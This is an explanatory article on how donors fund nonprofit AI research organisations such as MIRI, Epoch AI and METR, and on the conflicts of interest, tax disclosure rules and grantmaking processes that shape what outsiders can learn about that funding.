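# Donor funding and conflicts of interest at nonprofit AI research organisations

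## How donor money reaches nonprofit AI research organisations

A nonprofit AI research organisation has no owners and relies mainly on gifts and grants to study, build or test AI systems. OpenAI began as one in 2015 and later added a business, and many smaller groups still work in this form. A few rich people paid for much of the early work, including Dustin Moskovitz, who made his fortune at Facebook, Jaan Tallinn, who made his at Skype, and Sam Bankman-Fried, who made his in cryptocurrency. Bankman-Fried lost his fortune in November 2022, when his exchange FTX went bankrupt, and a court later sentenced him to 25 years in prison for fraud. When so few people pay for a field, outsiders have reason to ask who they are and whether their money affects the results.

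### Why a laboratory does without owners

A company can raise money by selling shares, but shareholders expect a return. This makes share sales a better fit for a laboratory with a product than for a group whose main output may be a warning about somebody else's product, or a safety method it wants to give away. LawZero (2025), Yoshua Bengio's Montreal laboratory, gave a similar reason at its launch, saying that being a nonprofit would leave it "insulated from market and government pressures". Evaluators, the outside organisations that test AI models or review developers' safety claims, have a further reason to seek independent funding. METR, which studies what advanced AI agents can do and whether their makers could lose control of them, publishes assessments of the companies that build such agents, and it says independent funding helps keep its research accurate.

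LawZero opened with nearly $30 million, according to The Decoder's *Yoshua Bengio launches LawZero to develop safe AI systems*. Its first donors included Tallinn, the Future of Life Institute (a charity that works on catastrophic risks from AI), Schmidt Sciences (the philanthropy of former Google chief Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy) and Open Philanthropy (the grantmaker funded by Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, since renamed Coefficient Giving). The Gates Foundation was also a donor by January 2026, according to Fortune (2026). It is fair to describe LawZero as "insulated from market pressures", but it still depends on donors to pay its researchers.

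### What a young organisation lives on

Timaeus, a group that studies how AI models develop during training, started in August 2023 with $143,000 from four "regrantors", according to Manifund's *Regranting in 2026*. Regrantors are people with knowledge of a field who receive a budget from donors and decide how to give it away. Manifund, a charity that runs such a programme, gives each regrantor $100,000 or more and expects them to make grants of $5,000 to $50,000 to early projects. Timaeus later merged with another group, Resolution, and the merger brought a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving, Coefficient's largest in AI safety. The case shows how much a first grant can matter to an organisation with no track record, but Manifund tells the story to raise money and picked its best cases, so it doesn't show how the typical small grant turns out.

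Groups this young often lack charity status, and most donor-advised funds (discussed below) will pay only established charities. A young group can instead use a fiscal sponsor, an existing charity that receives the money on the group's behalf, signs the grant agreement and passes the money on. Manifund offers donors this service in *Why self-fund your regranting* and asks large donors to cover a 5% fee for it.

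Once a group has a track record, foundation grants can far exceed its other funding. Epoch AI publishes data and benchmarks (standard tests of AI ability), and its *Funders* page lists every gift of $70,000 or more. The page lists nine grants from Coefficient Giving between June 2022 and October 2026, totalling $47.8 million. That is roughly 96% of the about $50 million in listed gifts with a stated amount. Most of Coefficient's money is for general support, which Epoch may spend as it likes. Some of it is restricted, meaning Epoch may spend it only on a stated purpose. For example, $2.74 million in March 2026 went to a public tracker of data centres.

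METR draws on a wider range of donors. It names the Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED, the conference organisation), the British government's AI Security Institute, about six foundations, and individuals at the trading firm Jane Street. It also takes money from donors who follow the Survival and Flourishing Fund's recommendations and from pooled funds such as Longview Philanthropy's, in which many donors combine their gifts and specialists choose the recipients. METR gives no amounts for these sources, so readers cannot tell whether any one of them dominates its funding.

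Some organisations also earn money from contracts, in which the payer, unlike a donor, gets something in return. METR has a small contract with the European AI Office. Epoch's customers have included OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI, the British government and the investment firms Sequoia and Bridgewater. Epoch says that it aims to charge at least what an industry consultant would, to avoid subsidising its partners, and that it puts any profit into its public research.

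Nonprofits also receive in-kind support, meaning goods or services rather than money. METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies, but it makes "significant" use of free tokens, the units those companies use to measure how much their models are used. An evaluator might be able to raise the money for tokens elsewhere, but only the developer can provide access to an unreleased model. Even the strictest rule about cash does not remove that dependence.

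### One gift by two routes

Suppose that a software founder wants to give $1 million to a small American laboratory that already has charity status.

A donor who wants to give a laboratory $1 million could set up a private foundation, which in US tax law is a charity usually funded by one person, family or company. She pays the money into the foundation, its board approves a grant, and the foundation sends the laboratory a cheque. A private foundation must publish the grants it makes, so anyone who opens its tax return will see the laboratory's name, the sum, and the name of the foundation, which very likely includes the donor's surname.

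A donor can also give through a donor-advised fund, an account at a sponsoring charity. The IRS (the US tax authority) explains that the sponsor has legal control of the money once it is paid in, while the donor keeps "advisory privileges" over where it goes. In testimony, the IRS gave the example of a donor who contributes $1,000,000, deducts the whole amount that year, and in later years advises the fund on which charities should receive it. The sponsor must be free to disregard the advice. If the donor recommends an AI laboratory and the sponsor makes the grant, the public record of the grant names the sponsor, not the donor. A laboratory that is a public charity (one with broad public support) need not publish the donor's name either.

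A research organisation may choose to name the donor behind a gift from a donor-advised fund (DAF). Epoch lists $600,000 from Tallinn in January 2025 and marks it "DAF donation", which identifies both the donor and the route. In its launch announcement, LawZero lists the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, a large sponsor of DAFs, among its donors. LawZero does not specify there whether the gift came from the foundation's own budget or from an unnamed adviser's account.

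If the laboratory had no charity status, the $1 million would also pass through a fiscal sponsor, which would usually make the money harder to trace. Manifund is a partial exception because its public index, *Where regrantors give*, lists 331 grants worth $5.1 million, with the regrantor's name and reasons for each. However, the regrantor chooses the project and is not necessarily the donor.

### When a gift creates a conflict of interest

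Much of the thinking about conflicts of interest comes from medicine, where companies pay for a great deal of the research. In *Understanding Financial Conflicts of Interest*, the political philosopher Dennis Thompson (1993) defined a conflict of interest as a situation in which professional judgment about a primary interest "tends to be unduly influenced by a secondary interest". Later writers repeat this definition, including Spevick (2003) in *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Biomedical Research*. The primary interest is whatever the professional's role exists to serve, such as valid research or a patient's welfare. The secondary interest, which may be money, promotion, fame or a favour to a friend, is usually harmless in itself.

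In 2009 a committee of the Institute of Medicine, an American advisory body on health, revised the definition of a conflict of interest. *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, a chapter of its report published by the National Academies, defines a conflict as circumstances that create a *risk* of undue influence, so a researcher can have a conflict and still do impeccable work. If she shades a result to please a donor, she has committed misconduct, which calls for different procedures.

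The committee argued that critics often cannot settle concerns about a conflict of interest by examining people's motives or checking their work, as those accused often suggest. Outsiders can rarely establish motives, and a serious attempt would be intrusive. Many of the people who rely on the work cannot judge it, and those who can may finish only after the harm is done. Many research decisions are also close calls with respectable arguments on either side, so an honest choice and a biased one may look the same.

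Conflicts of interest vary in severity. The committee would ask how large the secondary interest is (relative to an institution's budget, for instance), how long and close the relationship has been, how much discretion the researcher has, how much harm a distorted judgment could do, and who would hold the researcher to account. Coefficient Giving's funding of Epoch is considerable in size and duration, but that is not evidence that it has distorted any of Epoch's findings.

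The medical account needs adjusting to fit philanthropy. A drug company wants its drug to sell, so everyone knows which result it would prefer, whereas a philanthropist might want only good research. The laboratory still has a secondary interest in winning next year's grant, but this threatens its judgment only if staff believe the donor would prefer some answers to others. In AI, staff often have reason to believe this, because many donors hold firm views about how dangerous the technology is. If a donor also owns shares in an AI company, staff may have to guess at two preferences, which could conflict.

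A conflict of interest can be personal, as when a researcher owns stock in the company whose model she tests, or institutional, when it arises from the organisation's finances. Epoch, for example, invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks. The Institute of Medicine's *Institutional Conflicts of Interest* (2009) also counts senior officials' holdings as institutional, because those officials decide on the institution's behalf, and it includes gifts and grants from companies among the possible causes. Institutional conflicts are harder to police because everyone inside an institution has an interest in its income, whereas a dean can review a professor's consulting fees without gaining from them. The committee therefore wanted the governing board to take charge. In a survey it cites, only 38% of the medical schools that responded had a policy on the institution's own financial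 interests. A laboratory with a few dozen staff has fewer layers of review than a medical school, and a donor may sit on its board.

### Four ways a donor can matter

A donor can affect which questions a laboratory studies, what it finds, what it publishes and who governs it. People arguing about donors often mistakenly treat evidence of one kind of influence as evidence of another.

Influence over which questions get studied is the most open kind of donor influence, and it is often legitimate. If Coefficient Giving had not paid for a data centre tracker, Epoch might have built a smaller one or none. The funding is not evidence that the tracker's numbers are right or wrong. The harm, if any, is that other studies went unfunded, and these are hard to count.

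Most people who worry about funding worry that it will influence findings. A task force of the Association of American Universities listed ways financial bias can enter research, including the choice of protocol, the collection and analysis of data, and the hiring of staff. Researchers can introduce such bias without meaning to, and the Online Ethics Center's *Conflicts of Interest* argues that unintentional bias can be a worse threat than deliberate misconduct because the researcher is unaware of it. The comparable decisions in AI testing would be which tasks to include, how many attempts to give the model and what counts as a pass, and researchers have a lot of discretion over all of them.

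A research organisation can also reach an honest result and then delay, soften or withhold it. Epoch says that before it takes on a partner, it asks whether it will have "full editorial independence over publishable outputs", though it makes exceptions to publishing, for instance when it advises governments on sensitive topics. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes a policy that sorts information into six levels, from public to tightly held. The policy applies to funding and relationships with AI companies as well as to unreleased models. There are good reasons for such a policy, but some of the information an outsider would need to judge a conflict may be confidential as a result.

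A donor can take a board seat, help to choose the director or attach conditions to a founding gift. Donors can also exert subtler pressure without formal power. The Institute of Medicine pointed out that a chief executive's reputation and tenure may depend on the institution's financial health, which makes it awkward to question funders.

### Money from outside the AI field, and from inside it

Outside money comes from people and institutions that do not stand to gain if AI companies prosper. Inside money comes from the companies, their staff and their investors. The distinction matters a good deal for an evaluator such as METR, which has tightened its policy on inside money. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, once wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that METR was open to gifts from individual employees of AI laboratories if they were not senior decision-makers and such gifts stayed below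 half of its funding. METR now says it cannot accept donations made by, or at the direction of, employees of frontier AI companies, which build the most advanced models.

When the main fortunes came from Facebook and Skype, it was easy to distinguish donors outside the AI industry from insiders. Some of those donors then invested in AI companies, and a donor can become an insider this way without changing any grants. Moskovitz, for example, was an early investor in Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* reports that he and Tuna moved that stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so as not to profit personally.

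Founders and staff of AI companies now hold very large sums that they could donate. Anthropic's stock market debut in 2026 valued it at $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders have said they will give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the offering price. The company also matches its employees' gifts of shares, although many of the 5,300 employees cannot sell or give away most of their stock until the spring of 2027. OpenAI opened a share donation programme to current and former staff in November 2025. Storyboard18's *OpenAI employees can finally donate equity to charity after 18-month delay* (2025) describes a year and a half of frustration before the programme opened. Only some of this money will go to AI research, but Manifund reports that "everyone expects" a lot of it to reach AI safety soon.

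Much of this money will probably pass through donor-advised funds. Experts told CNBC (*OpenAI employees say company has thwarted efforts to donate equity*) that a charity can receive as much as 40% more when an employee gives shares this way instead of selling them first and giving cash. Donor-advised funds also make a rule like METR's harder to apply. An Anthropic engineer can put shares into an account at a sponsoring charity, which then grants cash in its own name, and the nonprofit receiving the grant won't know to refuse it unless someone reveals who advised the sponsor.

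Some nonprofit research organisations have more reason than others to refuse money from employees of AI companies. Manifund says that many of its best regrantors, who distribute budgets to projects they choose, have been such employees, because they can tell good research from bad. It now wants them to add their own money to those budgets. A group that works on pure theory and never judges a company's products gives up little by accepting this money, but an evaluator would be reporting on its donors' employer, and its findings could affect the value of the donors' remaining shares.

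Evidence on how this funding has worked comes from several sources. Tax filings and grant databases record the sums and dates of donations, and disclosure pages add whatever else an organisation chooses to publish. Lawsuits have made private letters public. Case histories trace money from disgraced donors. Researchers, mostly outside AI, have compared studies by funding source and used experiments and surveys to examine how people react when they learn who paid for a study.

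## Who paid in the early years, according to grant records and tax filings

American charities above a small size must file a yearly return, Form 990, which gives their income, spending and top salaries. For most charities, the public copy leaves out donors' names, so these have to come from other sources. Some funders publish databases of their grants, and some organisations thank their donors on a web page. Together these records show fairly well who funded the early organisations, though with some large gaps.

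### Twenty-five years of gifts to MIRI

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, which works to ensure that AI systems smarter than people have a good effect on the world, dates from 2000, long before most groups of its kind. Its best-known early backer was Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal. His foundation gave $1.63 million in all, according to MIRI's *Top Contributors*, which lists donors of $5,000 or more who chose to be listed. Tallinn gave almost the same amount under his own name. These were large sums for MIRI in its early days. Its donors gave a total of $1.42 million in 2010 and 2011, according to the tax returns summarised in ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*.

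Cryptocurrency brought much larger donations. In May 2021 MIRI announced that an anonymous investor had given it 3,001 MKR, voting tokens for the MakerDAO project, and that it had sold them for $15.6 million. According to MIRI's *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* (2021), the donor allowed MIRI to spend at most $2.5 million of the gift in each year from 2021 to 2024, and the rest from 2025. The day before the announcement, Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, sent MIRI a surprise gift worth $4.4 million.

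MIRI reported $25.8 million in contributions for 2021, 77% of it from two gifts. The 2021 total was about 42% of everything donors gave MIRI between 2010 and 2024. Contributions then fell to $1.6 million in 2022 and $0.6 million in 2024, a year in which MIRI spent $6.5 million. MIRI could spend that much because it had saved the 2021 money, and its net assets fell from $29.6 million to $15.2 million over the three years from 2022 to 2024. MIRI ran no fundraiser between 2019 and December 2025, so the drop in giving doesn't necessarily mean that donors had lost interest.

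MIRI hoped to raise $6 million when it resumed fundraising in 2025. About 350 donors gave $1.8 million, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which advises Tallinn on his grants, added $1.6 million in matching funds. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) suggests that weak cryptocurrency prices may have reduced giving, since donors with cryptocurrency fortunes had given a lot in boom years. Early in 2026, Moskovitz gave $10 million and an anonymous donor gave $2.9 million, together about seven times as much as the 350 donors had given.

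It is hard to tell from MIRI's own pages who its largest donor is. Open Philanthropy tops the list of named contributors with $15.9 million. That list omits the anonymous investor of 2021, who has given about $16.6 million in total, including an earlier gift of about $1 million. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* lists this investor first among twelve donors who have each given at least $500,000. Three of the twelve are anonymous Ethereum investors. Neither list shows Moskovitz's $10 million under his name. Adding it to Open Philanthropy's grants, which came mostly from his fortune, makes him and Tuna the largest source, with roughly $26 million.

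Anonymity also makes mistakes hard to catch. In its 2021 announcement, MIRI dated the anonymous investor's earlier gift to 2017, but its transparency page dates that gift to 2018 and attributes a 2017 gift to a different donor. Outsiders have no way to find out which date is right.

Some large donors also help to govern MIRI, which is only apparent when its donor list and tax returns are read together. Edwin Evans, a software entrepreneur who has given $639,196, is listed as board chair in every return from 2014 to 2022 and remained on the board afterwards. Blake Borgeson has given $510,492 and was the board's secretary in 2023 and 2024. MIRI paid neither of them. Charities often ask generous supporters to join their boards, and there is nothing improper about it, but grant databases alone don't show the overlap.

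### The groups that started after 2020

Several newer organisations relied on one funder, Open Philanthropy, from the start. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), founded by the researcher Paul Christiano in 2021, studies how to make AI systems act on human intentions. Open Philanthropy lists two grants to ARC, of $265,000 and $1.25 million, which Good Ventures' *Alignment Research Center* dates to March and November 2022. Also in November 2022, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco group that does technical research and tries to build up the field, received $5.16 million for general support, according to Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety*. FTX also gave money to some of these groups in 2022.

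Redwood Research, which looks for ways to keep advanced AI in line with human interests, received about $25.4 million from Open Philanthropy across several rounds. Open Philanthropy recommended four grants totalling $9.42 million in 2021, when Redwood was new. In 2022 it added $10.7 million over 18 months, and later another $5.3 million. Redwood now runs on a $36 million grant from the same funder, which has since changed its name, according to Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*.

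Even when a funder publishes its grants, the figures don't always match. Good Ventures lists two grants totalling $8.79 million for Redwood's start-up support, while Open Philanthropy lists four totalling $9.42 million. The most likely explanation is that another legal entity paid the other two. Redwood's staff also reviewed Open Philanthropy's page before it was published, so it is not an independent account.

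A funder's database lists the amount of each grant but not the recipient's total income, which appears in tax returns that don't name the donors. Grant records show that one donor gave large sums to ARC, Redwood and CAIS early on, but not what share of their budgets this money made up.

The table sets out the early large donors of each organisation, with the Allen Institute for AI for contrast.

| Organisation | Founded | Early large donor | Source of the fortune | Sum on record |
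|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 2000 | Thiel Foundation | PayPal and venture capital | $1.6 million |
| MIRI | 2000 | Jaan Tallinn | Skype and Kazaa | $1.6 million |
| MIRI | 2000 | Vitalik Buterin | Ethereum | $5.4 million |
| MIRI | 2000 | Anonymous investor | Ethereum | About $16.6 million |
| MIRI | 2000 | Open Philanthropy | Mostly Facebook | $15.9 million |
| Allen Institute for AI | 2013 | Paul Allen | Microsoft | $125 million in 2018 |
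| ARC | 2021 | Open Philanthropy | Mostly Facebook | $1.5 million in 2022 |
| Redwood Research | 2021 | Open Philanthropy | Mostly Facebook | $9.4 million in 2021 |
| CAIS | 2022 | Open Philanthropy | Mostly Facebook | $5.2 million in 2022 |
| Epoch AI | 2022 | Open Philanthropy | Mostly Facebook | $2.0 million in June 2022 |
| METR | 2023, out of ARC | Audacious Project | Many donors | Not stated by METR |

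Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, launched the Allen Institute in Seattle in 2013 to develop AI, and for years it was much richer than the safety groups. His gift of $125 million in February 2018 was about twice what all of MIRI's donors gave in the 15 years to 2024. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Donors Pour $583 Million Into Artificial-Intelligence Programs and Research* (2018) counted $583.5 million in publicly announced gifts to nonprofit AI work since 2015. They came from nine donors, five of them technology moguls. Dependence on one or two technology fortunes is therefore not peculiar to people who worry about AI catastrophe. (OpenAI, too, began with gifts and pledges from a handful of rich people.)

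The AI Now Institute is a New York group that studies the social effects of AI and often criticises the industry. It relies on foundations that fund many causes besides AI, and has taken no corporate money since 2022.

### Working out Epoch AI's dependence on one funder

Epoch AI is the best case for measuring funding concentration because it publishes both donors' names and amounts. As of November 2026, its funder page listed $47,845,707 from Coefficient Giving and $2,211,000 from the other donors with a stated amount, so Coefficient gave 95.6% of the stated total.

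That calculation leaves out gifts under $70,000, income from contracts, and a grant from Schmidt Sciences whose amount Epoch does not give. Coefficient's share would fall below 90% only if the missing gifts totalled about $3.1 million, more than all the other donors' stated gifts combined. The effect of contract income is harder to judge because Epoch names its customers but not the fees they paid. Epoch says that most of its funding comes from grants and donations.

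Coefficient's share was high even before its October 2026 grant of $22.7 million, which makes up nearly half of the listed total. Before that month its share was already 93%, and in 2025, the year with the most varied giving, it was 86%.

The rest of the money also comes from fewer sources than there are named donors. Tallinn gave $600,000 directly, and another $646,000 came through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributed only his money in its 2025 round. If the same was true in 2026, less than $1 million of Epoch's $50 million in listed gifts came from anyone other than Coefficient and Tallinn. This concentration would matter most if either funder stopped giving.

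METR's list of supporters is longer. Besides the Audacious Project, it includes the Pew Charitable Trusts, whose money originally came from the Sun Oil company, and the Packard Foundation, which a founder of Hewlett-Packard set up. It also includes newer technology donors, such as the Sijbrandij Foundation, whose money comes from the software company GitLab, and Dylan Field, a co-founder of the design company Figma. Coefficient Giving isn't named, although the list ends with "many others".

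METR probably has a broader donor base than Epoch, but its donor list omits amounts, and its tax return doesn't supply them. ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research* reports that METR received $13.6 million in contributions in 2024, or 99.7% of its revenue, with no breakdown by donor. Epoch's page names nine donors and gives amounts, which show that its funding is less diversified than the names alone would suggest.

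### How Coefficient Giving chooses

At Coefficient Giving, which provides so much of the funding, a staff member called the grant investigator usually starts the process by identifying a promising person or organisation and arranging a conversation. Coefficient finds most of its grantees this way and only occasionally invites open applications. The investigator writes a short case for senior colleagues and, if they agree, looks into the plan, its challenges and what the group would do with different amounts of money. This typically takes one to three months and about 20 hours of the applicant's time. The investigator then submits a fuller case to a manager and senior leaders, who usually decide within a week or two.

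Legally, that decision is only a recommendation. Another body must approve and pay the grant, such as the Good Ventures Foundation, the Silicon Valley Community Foundation or one of Coefficient's own charities. In practice, over 99.5% of the grants that leaders have approved were funded, according to Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process*, and in most of the exceptions the recipient had asked to cancel or postpone.

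Programme staff have a good deal of freedom. Some senior staff control a small pool for "discretionary" grants that skip the standard approval. Coefficient Giving's *Our Grantmaking So Far*, in an update from 2017, described a rule that required senior staff to understand and support the case for at least half of each programme officer's grantmaking, with more latitude for officers on the rest. The reasoning was that an expert with room to act will make better grants than a committee that has to agree on everything. This freedom also means that one person's view of which research is promising can have a large influence in a small field.

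Tuna chairs the board of the company that employs the grant staff, and Moskovitz and two others also sit on it, according to Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure*. Their seats give Tuna and Moskovitz authority over the staff who choose grants, but aren't evidence that they pick individual grants.

Coefficient Giving acknowledges that many of its staff have close ties to the groups it funds. Investigators must list relatives, partners, close friends, former employers, mentors and financial interests that could overlap with their grants, and update the list at least once a year. Its lawyers may then tell the other approvers, bring in an independent reviewer or remove the investigator from the grant. The *Conflict of Interest Policy* also discourages staff from joining grantees' boards and bars them from trading shares on a restricted list. These rules are sensible for staff, but the public summary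 doesn't cover the investments of the donors whose money they give away, where an institutional conflict would be more likely to arise.

### How the Survival and Flourishing Fund chooses

Tallinn takes advice from a changing panel of outsiders. In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund recruited twelve "recommenders" to evaluate applications, nine of whom agreed to be named publicly. Six worked on the main track, three on a fairness track and three on a freedom track. Tallinn was the only funder in that round, although other rounds had more than one.

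Each recommender enters a curve for every organisation rather than voting on each application. The curve shows how much good the recommender thinks the next dollar would do there. Suppose a recommender thinks the first $100,000 for laboratory A would do 10 units of good per dollar and the next $100,000 only 4, while the first $100,000 for laboratory B would do 7. If she had $200,000 to allot, she should give each laboratory $100,000, because B's first $100,000 would do more good than A's second.

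Tallinn enters his own curves, showing how much he values letting each recommender direct the next dollar. The software combines all the curves and simulates many ways of dividing the money. The recommenders discuss the results and revise their curves, and Tallinn can make final adjustments. An artificial "mean recommender", which averages everybody's curves, also gets a share. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* gives the round's total as $34.33 million, far above the $10 million to $20 million the fund had expected. For 2026 the fund planned $10 million to $20 million for its main track alone, up from an estimate of $6 million to $12 million for that track in 2025.

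Under this system, a project can receive a large recommended grant if a few people are enthusiastic, even if others are not. The recommended grant to MIRI was $1.607 million, with $1.561 million from the freedom track, $46,000 from the main track and nothing from the fairness track. A committee that needed a consensus would probably have given MIRI much less.

Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, MIRI's chief executive and president, were two of the six main-track recommenders. This is a conflict of interest by the medical definition, whatever recusal rules applied. There is no sign in the figures that the two men steered money to MIRI, since 97% of its grant came from a track on which neither served. But the field is so small that a funder that wants expert advisers will often end up asking people whose organisations need money.

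Recommenders also have little time. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who has served in three rounds, reports in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* that he worked well beyond the required hours in 2024 and 2025 and still could not seriously investigate every promising application. He writes that "substantial reliance on heuristics was inevitable". This presumably favours applicants whom the recommenders already know.

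### Pledges, payers and hidden names

A total drawn from these databases would include some money that donors have not paid. About $9.7 million of the $34.33 million in the 2025 SFF round was in matching pledges, which Tallinn pays only if other donors also give. METR's $548,000 included $428,000 in matching pledges. MIRI earned its match, but other groups may not have. OpenAI's founding donors announced $1 billion in pledges in 2015 but paid only a fraction of that amount.

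The funder named on a list may also not be the person who provided the money. Coefficient advises donors besides Moskovitz and Tuna. One of them, whom Coefficient Giving's *Custom grant portfolios* describes only as "a private donor", chooses AI safety grants one at a time. Such donors can pay recipients directly or have Coefficient pay them. Some funders that look separate share a donor. The Survival and Flourishing Fund and another programme, Lightspeed Grants, ran rounds at the same time in 2023 with different recommenders, but Tallinn was the largest funder of both. A laboratory that listed the two as separate supporters would look less dependent on him than it was.

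Donor-advised funds can hide a donor's identity. Epoch chose to name three donors who gave through them: Tallinn, Likith Govindaiah and Carl Shulman. Their gifts total $1.1 million, half of what Epoch lists from donors other than Coefficient Giving. Coefficient's database also has gaps, because the funder publishes "many" of its grants and makes exceptions where publication could put people at risk.

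### A critic's total

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of technology culture and a critic of what she calls AI doom, has tried to add up the funding across the whole field. Her earlier tally came to more than $1 billion, much of which she traced to Moskovitz, Tallinn, Buterin and Bankman-Fried. She links them to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with time and money. Fortune (2025) reported that in November 2025 David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, cited her research to argue that the public's distrust of AI was manufactured.

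In October 2026 Weiss-Blatt published a map with a total of $2.879 billion. The total combines past grants with projections of future ones, so not all of it has been paid. Projections in this field depend heavily on share prices. That September Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, projected that AI wealth would add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy overall, but only if Anthropic and OpenAI listed their shares, Stan reported. A total that includes projections could therefore change by hundreds of millions of dollars without any new grants.

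Her work also covers hundreds of groups, many of which campaign for regulation or a halt to advanced AI and do no research. Such a total could also include the same dollar twice. MIRI's donor list, for example, includes $788,994 from the EA Funds Long-Term Future Fund, which collects money from other donors.

Weiss-Blatt's narrower claim, that a small circle supplied much of the money, is easier to defend because MIRI's and Epoch's own figures support it. Grant records are not evidence for or against Sacks's claim, which is about how the money affected public opinion.

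## What must be disclosed about donors, and what organisations choose to disclose

The law permits most of the gaps in the grant records. American law requires a charity to report its largest donors to the tax authority, but usually lets it withhold their names from the public. British regulators expect trustees to consider whose money they take, but don't require them to publish a list of donors. Outsiders otherwise depend on what a laboratory or its funders choose to publish.

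### What an American tax return shows

On Form 990, the IRS asks whether a charity has a written conflict of interest policy, whether officers and directors must disclose their interests every year, and how the charity enforces the policy. Tax law doesn't require such a policy, so a charity can answer "no" without penalty. The IRS's instructions define a conflict narrowly, as a situation in which someone in authority could gain financially from a decision made for the charity. This definition covers a director who owns shares in a company that her laboratory tests, but not the institutional conflict of interest that arises when a laboratory gets 90% of its income from one donor. A charity can therefore answer "yes" even if its policy doesn't address its dependence on donors.

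Donors' names go on an attachment called Schedule B. Most charities must list everyone who gave $5,000 or more that year. A charity with broad public support need only list donors whose gifts also exceed 2% of its total contributions, so one that received $20 million could leave out anyone who gave less than $400,000. The IRS sees the names, but a public charity can remove them from the copy it shows the public. Advocacy groups organised under section 501(c)(4) of the tax code, which can do more political work than charities, have not had to give the IRS their donors' names since 2020.

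Private foundations must disclose more. Their return, Form 990-PF, makes public their investments, grants and large donors. It could reveal a donor's stake in an AI company, but it may not be detailed enough. Good Ventures' latest available return reported $10.1 billion in assets and named hundreds of public stocks, but grouped private equity and venture capital under generic headings, according to Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted*. Anthropic does not appear by name. Its shares could be under one of those headings, another entity could hold them, or the return could predate the transfer. The public knows about the stake mainly because Moskovitz has talked about it and journalists have reported it.

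California also used to require charities that raised money in the state to give its attorney general an unredacted Schedule B, the federal form that lists their major donors. The attorney general was supposed to keep it confidential and use it to police fraud. Two conservative charities sued, and in *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021) the Supreme Court struck down the requirement by six votes to three. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that people may be afraid to support a cause if the state demands their names, so the state must tailor its demand narrowly to an important interest. California collected the schedules from tens of thousands of charities but rarely used them to start an investigation. It had also posted nearly 2,000 of them online by mistake. In dissent, Justice Sonia Sotomayor objected that the majority had struck down the rule for every charity, even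 though most had not shown that disclosure would harm their donors.

The decision left the federal Schedule B in place. But if a state may not collect every charity's donor list, even in confidence, it would have great difficulty defending a law requiring every AI laboratory to publish its donors. A narrower law, such as one requiring evaluators to disclose money from the companies they evaluate, would probably be easier to defend.

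### The public support test

Donors to a nonprofit AI laboratory can stay off the public record only if the laboratory is a public charity rather than a private foundation. A laboratory funded by gifts usually qualifies as a public charity by getting at least a third of its support from the public, measured over the latest five years. The IRS counts each private donor's gifts towards that third only up to 2% of total support, so that a charity can't qualify as publicly supported when one rich person pays for nearly everything.

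Suppose a laboratory receives $10 million over five years, $8 million from one donor and $2 million from many small ones. Only $200,000 of the large donor's money, or 2% of the $10 million total, counts as public support. If none of the small donors gave more than $200,000, all of their $2 million counts. Public support is therefore $2.2 million, or 22% of the total, which is below the one-third threshold.

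The laboratory might still qualify. A charity with at least 10% public support can pass a second test by showing, among other things, that it is trying to attract more donors. A charity in its first five years has time to build support, and an older one may be able to exclude a windfall from the calculation. If the laboratory did not qualify, it would become a private foundation and would owe tax on its investment income, face strict limits on dealings with its main donors and have to publish their names.

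If the $8 million came through a donor-advised fund, all of it would usually count as public support, because most sponsors of these funds are publicly supported charities and the regulations exempt gifts from such charities from the 2% cap. The exemption would not apply if the donor had earmarked the money for the laboratory when she paid it into the fund. The IRS proposed in a 2017 notice to treat grants from these funds as gifts from the person who funded the account, but it had not put the proposal into force by 2025.

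| How the $8 million arrives | How much of it counts as public support | Public share |
|---|---|---|
| From the donor or her private foundation | $0.2 million | 22% |
| From a donor-advised fund, under the existing regulations | $8 million | 100% |
| From a donor-advised fund, under the 2017 proposal | $0.2 million | 22% |

The laboratory depends equally on one person in all three cases. The route also affects what outsiders can learn, because a public charity's return includes the calculation. Even with all the names removed, a reader would see that $7.8 million came from large donors above the cap in the first case, and zero in the second.

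A charity can depend almost entirely on one funder and still appear, for tax purposes, to have wide public backing. MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers, illustrates this. Its *Financial Transparency* lists cash gifts totalling about $20.9 million for 2025, of which $20 million, or 96%, came from Coefficient Giving or Good Ventures. About $15.5 million of this arrived through two large sponsors of donor-advised funds, National Philanthropic Trust and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. If those sponsors' grants count in full, roughly 80% of the year's gifts would be public support. If the IRS attributed all the Coefficient money to a single donor, the figure would be about 6%. These figures are only an illustration, since the actual test covers five years and Coefficient advises more than one donor.

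### British guidance on accepting and returning gifts

The Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, published guidance in 2024 on accepting, refusing and returning donations. It told trustees to start from the position that they will accept a gift, since a charity needs money to do its work. They must refuse some gifts, such as money they know to be stolen or a gift with an unlawful condition. In other cases they have to weigh the money against the harm it might do and record their reasons. Merely disliking a donor is not a good enough reason to refuse a gift.

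A London charity that tests AI models might be offered £2 million by the founder of a company whose model it is about to test. The gift would be legal and would pay for a lot of testing. But if accepting it led governments to stop trusting the charity's reports, the charity could lose more than £2 million worth of useful work. The trustees could reasonably refuse the gift on those grounds. A charity that studied the mathematics of neural networks and did not test products would find it harder to justify refusing.

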